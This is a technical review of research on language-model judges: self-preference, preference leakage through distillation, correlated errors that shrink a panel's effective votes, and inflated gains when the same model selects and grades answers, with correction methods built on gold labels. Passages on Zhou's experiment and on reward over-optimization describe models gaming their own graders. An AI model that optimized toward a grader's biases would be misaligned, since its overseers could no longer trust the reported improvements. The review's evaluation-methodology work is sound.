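Judges can favor their own answers without being told who wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task with no generated text to judge, and self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. Labels could still bias the judges, which gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, even when the label was false. But in an ordinary benchmark with hidden names, self-preference seems to depend on the text itself.

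Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favor text that is familiar to them. They measure familiarity by perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gives to token *i* after reading the earlier ones, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model usually assigns low perplexity to its own answers.

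Of six open models, four favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For those four, the effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, so self-preference could be a by-product of familiarity. Newer Llama models were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, because they couldn't obtain its probabilities.

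Chen and colleagues also found evidence that style has an effect. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, which cut the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The remaining 7.2 points may come from content, which the rewriting was meant to preserve.

### Preference Leakage

Distillation can pass on a model's taste. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. If WR(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, the preference leakage score is

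$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{WR}(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, each student averages 50% and the score is 20%. Li and colleagues examined three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers: they are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. The table shows the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over two benchmarks.

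| Relation between the writer of the training answers and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The inheritance results mean that a judge's preferences persisted through two rounds of training, from the judge to one student and from that student to the next. However, the leakage score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Perhaps neither judge favored its own student, or perhaps both had the same preferences, which the score would miss because it detects only differences between the two judges' preferences.

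The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. The students had evidently picked up traits of their teachers. Rewriting to remove stylistic traits roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting traits had nearly the same effect.

Leakage also depended on the training method, and imitation produced by far the most. Students that learned from a large model's choices between pairs of answers had a leakage score of 5.2%, and models that only saw four sample answers in the prompt had −2.7%. This is a reason for caution about models trained to imitate fused answers, like those in *From Drafts to Answers*, if the grader is related to the fuser. A fuser that relies on a prompt is closer to the models that only saw sample answers, except that it also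 reuses wording from the candidates.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Error consistency, the measure on which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build their own, corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

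Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are their accuracies. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

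Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to hard questions without an answer key. Every judge approved more answers from models similar to itself, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

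Kim and colleagues show how shared errors distort scores. They graded models against a judge's own answers, so models got credit for repeating the judge's mistakes and lost credit for answering correctly where the judge was wrong. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the judge, and understated that of stronger models.

### How many votes a panel is worth

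A panel of graders should catch individual mistakes, but only if its members make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The key was the most common label among 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ̄, the effective number of votes is

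$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The measured correlation between the nine judges was 0.391, so together they count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. They would count as nine if they were uncorrelated and as one if they were perfectly correlated. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

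Counting each vote as new evidence leads to overconfidence when judges share errors. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely beforehand. One "yes" makes the odds 7 to 3. Nine independent "yes" votes would make them (7/3)<sup>9</sup>, or about 2,050 to 1. If the nine votes carry only as much evidence as two independent ones, the odds are 5.4 to 1, and the unanimous panel is wrong about one time in six.

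Some of Kohli's items are ambiguous, which lowers the count for any panel. Simulated panels of ten people scored only 4.0 to 5.8 by the same formula. But the nine models did no better on a task closer to benchmark grading. When they judged which of two answers was better, they were worth 1.99 votes. Using models from different developers helped little, since the average correlation was 0.389 between developers and about 0.436 within them.

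The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Two judges with that correlation are equivalent to 1.25 independent votes under the formula. OpenRouter's grader and the model that checked it were newer versions of these two models. If they are as correlated on research reports, the check added about a quarter of an independent vote.

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) extended the test to 32 models and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on three sets of questions. They show that the count depends on the purpose. For estimating how people's labels are divided, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. On a third measure, how varied the judges' departures from human opinion are, the panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. This highest count doesn't guarantee an accurate average, because varied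 departures can still fail to cancel out.

Adding more judges would hardly have helped, because the 32 had already reached 94 to 96% of the projected limit for estimating how labels are divided. Li and colleagues got better results by changing which judges they used. They started with the five or seven most accurate and replaced at most two with judges that were less accurate but also less similar to the others. This raised the measure of variety by 25 to 56% and the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

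Another approach is to model the dependence between judges. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, separately for each possible true label. Using these estimates can reverse a majority verdict. Suppose two judges always vote together when the truth is "no", and wrongly say "yes" 30% of the time. When the truth is "yes", they usually disagree, and both say "yes" only 20% of the time. Two "yes" votes are then evidence for "no", because they are more likely when the truth is "no".

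On three real tasks, the method was more accurate than weighted voting that assumes independence, raising accuracy from 82.0% to 91.2% in the best case. Kohli gained much less from more sophisticated aggregation. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, but they did not model the dependence. A method that did model it gave erratic results.

None of these methods can detect a bias that every judge shares if the only data are the judges' own votes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives a possible example of such a bias. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from model judges, but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. The difference was only just statistically significant.

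### What cancels in self-fusion

A test of self-fusion has some protection against these biases, because it compares a model with itself. If a grader's score for an answer is its quality *Q* plus a bias *b*, the measured gain is

$$(Q_{\text{fused}} - Q_{\text{single}}) + (b_{\text{fused}} - b_{\text{single}})$$

When one model writes all the text in both arms of a comparison, the grader's preference for that model's text is about the same in each arm and largely cancels. Suppose the true scores are 60 for single answers and 63 for fused ones, and the model grades its own text five points too generously. The measured scores are then 65 and 68, and the three-point gain is still correct. The bias may not cancel when the fused answers come from different models, because text from the grader or related models may appear in only one arm. It also may not cancel when a selector chooses among candidates,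 because the selector can pick the ones the grader overrates.

The cancellation is only approximate for win rates against another model. In the notation of the DBG score, an improvement in δ from 0 to 0.5 raises an unbiased win rate from 50% to 62%. If the grader has a constant bias of 1 towards the system, the same improvement raises the win rate from 73% to 82%, so self-preference makes the gain look smaller, at 9 percentage points instead of 12. Self-preference can make the gain look slightly larger for a system that starts well behind its opponent.

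The bias would not cancel if fusion made text more familiar to the grader. That could happen in four steps.

1. The fuser keeps what the candidates have in common and drops much of what appears only once.
2. The common material is what the model was most likely to write, so the fused answer has lower perplexity for that model than a typical single answer.
3. The grader is the same model or has a similar prior, so the fused answer is also more familiar to the grader.
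4. The grader overrates familiar text.

There is some evidence for the first and last steps. Wu and colleagues' fuser kept almost everything that appeared in all three candidates but only about half of what appeared in just one, although those candidates came from different models. None of the studies cited here measures the perplexity of fused answers, so the middle steps are a hypothesis, and it could well be wrong. A fuser that combines unusual details from several reports may produce less predictable text than any of them. A lower temperature in the fusing call could also make the text more predictable, even if fusion itself does not.

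Shared errors can also distort the measured gain if fusion makes them more common. If fusion only leaves a false claim in place and the grader accepts it, both arms get the same undeserved credit, and the measured gain is still right. In the pen problem, 60% of single answers rounded down, and the majority of five was wrong 68% of the time. Suppose the other answers are right, the fuser follows the majority, and the grader has no answer key and also rounds down. Measured accuracy then rises from 60% to 68%, while true accuracy falls from 40% to 32%.

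The grader's error can also hide a real improvement. If the fuser works out that the school needs nine packs, this grader marks the correct answer as wrong and records a loss. The studies cited here also do not test whether shared errors inflate or hide the gains from self-fusion in practice, since none compares how often a grader accepts false claims in fused and single answers.

The risk is probably greater for win rates than for *DRACO*, because *DRACO*'s rubrics contain many of the correct facts and the grader relies less on what it learned in training. In OpenRouter's self-fusion test, Opus 4.8 wrote the reports in both arms, so the Gemini grader's preference for its own writing can't explain the gain, but a preference for more typical text could explain part of it.

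## When the aggregator and the grader share a taste

A selector chooses answers partly for their quality and partly for features it overrates. On average, a grader that overrates the same features gives higher scores for both, while a grader with different tastes gives higher scores only for the quality.

### Best-of-N with two judges

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose a selector and a grader each score N candidate answers to the same question. Let *q* be an answer's true quality, *s* the selector's score and *g* the grader's, and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them across the candidates. Assume all three are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the average of one rises linearly with another.

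1. The selector returns the candidate with the highest *s*. On average, this is *m*(N) standard deviations above the mean, where *m*(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for 16.
2. An answer one standard deviation above the mean on *s* is, on average, *r<sub>sq</sub>* standard deviations above the mean in quality. This gives the true gain.
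3. By the same reasoning, the grader's score for the chosen answer rises by *r<sub>sg</sub>* *m*(N) of the grader's own standard deviations.
4. Suppose the grader is calibrated, in the sense that one extra unit of quality earns one extra mark on average. Its marks are then quality plus noise, and their standard deviation is 1/*r<sub>gq</sub>* times that of quality. Multiplying by this converts the grader's gain into units of quality.

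$$\text{true gain} = r_{sq}\,m(N), \qquad \text{measured gain} = \frac{r_{sg}}{r_{gq}}\,m(N)$$

The table shows the gains with eight candidates when both judges correlate 0.5 with quality.

| Selector and grader | Correlation between their scores | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Partly shared errors | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| The same model | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.85 |

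If each judge's scores have a 0.5 correlation with quality, two judges with independent errors still correlate a little with each other (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), because both respond to quality. The measured gain is correct when one of them aggregates the answers and the other grades the result. When the same model aggregates and grades, the measured gain is four times the true one. This figure assumes the model scores an answer the same way twice. Real graders are less consistent, so the actual figure would be somewhat lower.

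In the middle row, the two judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.47. The average correlation among Kohli's nine judges was 0.39, on a different kind of task. If the correlation here were also 0.39, the measured gain would be about 1.5, still more than twice the true gain.

Adding candidates raises the measured gain and the real gain in proportion, so the gap between them widens but their ratio stays the same. A better judge lowers the ratio of measured to real gain. If the model's scores correlated 0.9 with quality, grading its own selections would overstate the gain by only 23%.

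Real correlations may well be below 0.5. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. GPT-5's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, which is the correlation that matters for selection. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts where all the candidates were good or all were poor.

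In the normal model, selector quality is *r<sub>sq</sub>*, so GPT-5 should have captured 27% of the possible gain, but it captured 21%. Two thirds of the candidate pairs got identical marks, which probably explains the shortfall. On the same pairs, GPT-5 captured 61% of the possible gain when it compared the two answers with each other and 21% when it scored them separately.

With a correlation of 0.27, a model grading its own selections would measure about 14 times the gain that an equally good independent grader would. It would overstate the true gain by less than that, because real graders aren't calibrated. In Landesberg's data, one extra point of quality raised the mark by only 0.18. With marks this compressed, an independent grader would measure less than a fifth of the true gain, while GPT-5 grading its own selections would measure about two and a half times the true gain, leaving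 ties aside. Raw benchmark scores can therefore make the inflation look smaller, and can also understate a real gain.

### Over-optimization

Researchers who train models on human preferences have long had a version of this problem. They can't ask people about every answer, so they optimize against a reward model instead. The reward model is a proxy, and optimizing too hard against it can make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model in place of the human judges. They trained smaller proxies on its verdicts, used a proxy to pick the best of *n* answers, and checked the picks with the large model. The large model's score followed

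$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. If the proxy were also the grader, a chart of the results would show steady improvement throughout.

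Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is random error in the proxy, some of which gets selected along with quality. If quality and error are both normal, the real share of the proxy's reported gain is

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

This equals *r<sub>sq</sub>*², or a quarter in the table's bottom row, which is the same result as before. If this were the only cause, true quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, in which strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

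Aggregation usually uses three to 16 candidates, which keeps *d* below 1.4. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. In a single round of selection, an overstated gain therefore seems more likely than an actual loss, although a poor enough selector could cause a loss even with few candidates.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the peak true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to build the proxy. In their theory, 500 times as much data raises the limit by a factor of only about 1.4. They compare reward optimization to choosing among independent normal variables with noisy feedback, which gives some support to the assumption behind the calculation above.

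### Tests that check the grader

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which the same model selects and grades the answers. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged each one without running it. The system then returned a program the model had accepted, if there was one. Hidden tests showed whether the returned program worked.

| | One program | Best of 16 |
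|---|---|---|
| The model accepts it | 47% | 88% |
| It passes the tests | 27% | 29% |

The gain was about 41 points by the model's own grading, but the real gain was about two. The model's leniency inflated the score for single programs by 20 points, which would have cancelled in a comparison between the two arms. Selection added another 39 points of inflation that didn't cancel. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge that accepts nearly half of wrong programs, as this one did, will usually accept at least one if given 16 of them. The real gain may have been small partly because some problems had no working program to select.

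Zhou then gave both jobs to other models, using the same 1,920 programs. The acceptance rate for the chosen programs exceeded their pass rate by 38 points with the larger Qwen3-8B and by 52 with Gemma 3 12B. With Llama 3.1 8B, the acceptance rate was 11 points below the pass rate when the prompt told the model to be strict and 72 points above it when the prompt was more lenient, so the prompt's wording matters as well as the model.

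The overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou confirmed that the overstatement was small where models were already accurate. The risk is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where people most want gains.

Using a grader from another family helps only in part. Three judges from two families unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if they had erred independently. Zhou also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write maths answers that it would itself accept, with its step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Llama's acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's from 76% to 92%, so grading with either model would still have shown some of the false improvement. This was training rather than aggregation, but developers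 who train a model on its own selected answers take a similar risk.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* describes a similar check in information retrieval. The 2024 simulation used Umbrela, a language-model method for judging whether a document is relevant to a query. When Umbrela both performed the last ranking step and graded the results, 12 systems scored above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ranking. With human labels, the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) accordingly advises against grading a system with any procedure it may contain, even in a closely related form. According to *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), many studies warn of this circularity but few have measured it.

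In machine translation, this problem is called metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) used two language-model judges to select Chinese–English translations. The selections scored higher with the judge that chose them but lower on every metric designed for translation. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found that when selection raised a translation's automatic score, people did not always prefer the result. Selecting with several metrics worked better than selecting with one, because some metrics caught errors that others missed. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) avoided overlap between selection and grading by selecting with one metric and grading with five others, plus human raters for English–Japanese.

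### When Agents Disagree

Maryanskyy and colleagues compared five designs on 42 open-ended tasks, six in each of seven categories, including coding, creative writing and summarization. In each design, three model runs wrote candidate answers. Depending on the design, a panel of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3 picked one, the models that wrote the candidates voted for one, or Claude Sonnet fused them. The same panel then compared the final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means no gain.

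The panel graded its own picks in three of these five designs and had no part in picking the answer in the other two. Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with Gemini 2.0 Flash, GLM-5 and GPT-4o mini, none of which had helped pick the answers. GPT-4o mini rated 99.6% of comparisons as ties, so the last column uses only the other two models.

| Candidates from | Method | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent graders |
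|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Panel picks | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus three times | Panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The three models vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sonnet fuses | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The win rate's margin over 0.5 fell by 64% for the team with GPT-5.4, from 0.310 to 0.111, and by 47% for the team with Haiku, from 0.429 to 0.226. According to the paper's summary, win rates shrank by 53 to 67%, but those figures match how much the differences between designs shrank. The lead of picking over fusing, for instance, fell by 53%, from 0.631 to 0.299.

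Maryanskyy and colleagues consider the drop consistent with partial circularity, but overlap may explain less of it than the percentages suggest. Gemini 2.0 Flash called a tie in 77% of all its comparisons and GLM-5 in 50%, and ties pull every win rate towards 0.5. This pull could be strong, since the fused answers' distance from 0.5 also shrank by 41%, even though the panel hadn't picked them. If the same shrinkage applied to the other designs, the two mixed teams would have fallen to about 0.75 and 0.68 without any overlap. Only the further drops, to 0.726 and 0.611, would then be due to the panel grading its own picks. This rough correction is based on one design, but it makes the overlap effect look much smaller than half the margin.

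The study also has no baseline for Gemini or GPT-5.4 alone, so we can't tell how much picking among the answers added. If an Opus candidate normally ties with the single Opus answer, as the third row implies, a win rate of 0.929 is possible only if the panel picked Gemini or Haiku in at least about 86% of cases. These graders may simply prefer Gemini's answers to Opus's.

### Three samples from one model

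The design with three Opus candidates gained almost nothing, even when the panel graded its own picks. The independent graders then judged all 756 comparisons to be ties. Maryanskyy and colleagues conclude that the Opus answers were functionally identical, and take this as support for their assumption that a selector gains almost nothing from repeated samples.

That is hard to believe for these tasks, which include a poetry cycle and a courtroom dialogue. Two attempts at either at a temperature of 0.7 should differ in ways a reader would notice. GLM-5 found a difference in half of its comparisons overall but in none of these. The graders may have been insensitive, as the paper acknowledges, or the comparison may have been faulty. The paper also seems to handle ties inconsistently, since it reports a win rate of 0.000 for this design with all three graders, although every verdict was a tie.

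Maryanskyy and colleagues also cite the 0.512 as evidence that the panel doesn't overrate its own picks. This is weak evidence, because if the panel doesn't distinguish between the candidates, it has nothing to overrate. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when the candidates do differ.

Other studies do find gains from repeated samples. GLM-5.2 captured much of the possible gain when it picked among its own attempts at command-line tasks. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports sizeable gains from picking among one model's answers to open-ended questions, though the models were much smaller than Opus. A strong model's answers probably vary less in quality, and with three candidates even a perfect selector gains only 0.85 standard deviations. It would therefore be unsurprising if Opus gained only a little, but surprising if it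 gained nothing.

The fusion result is just as unusual. Sonnet's fused answers lost to a single Opus answer about four times in five, whereas fusion beat the best single model in Wang and colleagues' tests and in OpenRouter's. Maryanskyy and colleagues say this happened because fusion averages the candidates and so loses the best one. But in three languages, Khairi and colleagues' fused translations scored higher than the best candidate.

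The choice of fuser is a more likely explanation. The fuser was Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, so the test compared Sonnet's writing with Opus's. TrustedRouter's scores for the same five reports differed by 8.4 points depending on which model fused them. A test with Opus as the fuser, or with Sonnet answering alone as the baseline, would have helped separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Without one, the study is a poor basis for its general advice to select answers instead of fusing them.

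### A selector from the grader's family

In the best-of-N test by Zhang and colleagues, no model both selected and graded answers, but one selector, GPT-OSS-20B, came from the same family as the grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B each wrote up to 40 answers to each of 400 questions in science and medicine. Either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the system returned the one with the highest score.

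Both selectors beat a single answer in all 32 comparisons. Their average gain grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, a factor of 2.2. The normal model predicts a factor of 2.1, the ratio of *m*(40) to *m*(4). True and measured gains grow at the same rate in that model, so the close match doesn't show that the gains are real.

The two selectors are easier to compare in a second test, which used beam search. The model writes an answer one line at a time, and the selector repeatedly keeps the most promising unfinished answers. The table shows scores for the largest search, which generated 20 continuations at each step and kept five.

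| Answers written by | Subject | Single answer | GPT-OSS-20B selects | Qwen3-30B selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 36.5 | 46.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Science | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Medicine | 26.4 | 44.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 52.2 | 60.4 | 66.0 |

Qwen3-30B did better than GPT-OSS-20B in all 12 comparisons across three search sizes, by 5.6 points on average, even though GPT-OSS-20B is from the same family as the grader. It also did better whenever the selectors gave feedback for a revision instead of picking an answer. This suggests that sharing a family with the grader was not the main influence.

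A family advantage could still exist but be outweighed if Qwen3-30B is a better judge. Regrading the same answers with a large Qwen model would help settle this. If GPT-OSS-20B's selections did relatively worse under the Qwen grader, that would be evidence of a family effect.

Both selectors also saw the rubric that the grader used. If the rubric describes a good answer well, seeing it makes them better selectors. If it rewards something irrelevant, the selector looks for that feature and the grader credits it, even if the two models have nothing else in common. Either way, a user who asks a new question has no rubric to give the selector, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

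### Why fusion is different

The best-of-N formulas don't apply to fusion, because a fuser writes a new answer instead of returning its top-ranked candidate. Selection can't change the score when there is only one candidate, but a fuser that adds a summary table to everything it writes would get the same undeserved marks from a grader that favors tables, whether it started with one candidate or eight.

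Suppose fusion raises the fuser's score for an answer by Δ points without improving the answer, and raises the grader's score by a fraction ρ of that amount. The false gain is then ρΔ. With invented values of Δ = 5 and ρ = 0.4, it would be 2 points. The false gain need not grow with the number of candidates, although it might if the fuser uses the extra material to add more of what it overrates.

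Selection returns one of the candidates, so it can't inflate a score by more than the grader overrates the most overrated one. Fusion can exceed that limit by combining features the grader likes, such as one candidate's headings, another's table and a third's confident tone. But fusion can also correct the candidates' mistakes, so a shared taste could inflate a fused answer's score by more or less than a selected answer's.

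There is little direct evidence on which is more common. In Maryanskyy and colleagues' study, Sonnet fused answers and was also one of the three models that graded the results. It gave the fused answers a win rate of 0.234, while GPT-5-mini gave them 0.131 and DeepSeek 0.345. Sonnet showed no unusual preference for its own fused answers, but all three graders rated them worse than a single Opus answer, so this is not a good test of whether a grader would exaggerate a gain.

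## Estimating the true gain with independent evidence

An evaluator who knows how often a grader is wrong can correct its scores. When each answer is either right or wrong, the correction needs only the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). The evaluator estimates both from a sample of answers with gold labels, which are marks from people or an answer key that are treated as correct.

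The observed score is made up of the right answers the grader accepts and the wrong answers it fails to reject:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. The formula also works for win rates and for rubric criteria that the grader marks as met or unmet.

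The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If the grader has the same two error rates in both arms, the measured gain is *J* times the true gain, so grading errors can shrink a gain but can't create one. For example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, *J* is 0.7, and a true gain of ten points is measured as seven.

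### When the grader's errors differ between arms

Suppose fusion doesn't improve accuracy, and half the answers in each arm are right. The grader accepts 90% of right answers in both arms. It rejects 80% of wrong single answers but only 70% of wrong fused ones, because these read better.

| | Single answers | Fused answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Observed score | 55 | 60 | 5 |
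| Corrected with the single-answer error rates | 50 | 57.1 | 7.1 |
| Corrected with each arm's own error rates | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The grader's scores show a five-point gain that doesn't exist. Correcting both scores with error rates from the single answers makes the false gain larger, because the correction divides the difference between the scores by *J*, which is less than 1. The evaluator has to measure the grader's accuracy separately in each arm.

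Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data. Mistral Large graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Mistral's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so Mistral could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
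|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw grader marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The first two estimates show the wrong model as clearly better, and the third is too imprecise to use. On maths questions, the data were compatible with equal values of *J* for the two models, yet the shared correction turned a true difference of 0.3 points into a clear deficit of 8.9. So an evaluator can't assume equal error rates just because a small sample shows no difference.

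The arms of a self-fusion test come from one model, so the grader's error rates probably differ less between arms than they did between Gemma and Qwen. But the gains from self-fusion are also smaller than many differences between models. Lee and colleagues' basic method assumes that the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, not on its length or style. That assumption is in doubt for fused answers.

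If grading error alone produced OpenRouter's 6.7-point gain from self-fusion, the grader must have wrongly accepted an extra 16% of the unmet criteria in the fused reports. This estimate ignores weights and penalties, and it would be somewhat lower if the grader also wrongly accepted unmet criteria in single reports. An error difference that large seems unlikely with a detailed rubric, but a smaller one could account for part of the gain. Thomas doesn't report the grader's error rates for single or fused reports.

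Measuring these rates takes many gold labels. In the invented case, suppose people mark 300 answers from each arm, half of which are right. Even with unlimited grader scores, the 95% interval for the corrected gain would be about ±9 points. The 600 human marks alone would give about ±8 points, so the grader's scores would not make the estimate more precise.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If half the answers are right and the grader is equally accurate on right and wrong ones, the grader must be at least 85% accurate. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

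### Adding grader scores to a few gold labels

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the grader's average and uses the gold labels to estimate how far off it is. Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced it in 2023. In its simplest form, where *g* is the grader's score and *h* the gold label, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \text{average of } g \text{ on unlabelled answers} \;+\; \text{average of } (h-g) \text{ on labelled answers}$$

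For example, suppose a grader accepts 60% of 10,000 fused answers. People label another 200, and the grader accepts 61% of these while the people accept 51%. The grader's rate is ten points too high, so the corrected estimate is 50%. A refined version gives the grader less weight when its scores predict the human labels poorly, and uses only the labels when the scores don't predict them at all.

To estimate a gain, the evaluator can subtract the single answer's score from the fused answer's score on each question and apply the same formula to the differences. This corrects for uneven grading without modeling its cause. In Fiedler's biology test, the refined version correctly showed Gemma ahead, but it put the lead at 14.9 points, three times the true figure.

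The labelled answers should be a random sample of the answers being tested. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label. An evaluator who asks for more human labels wherever fusion seems to score better needs a method that doesn't make this assumption.

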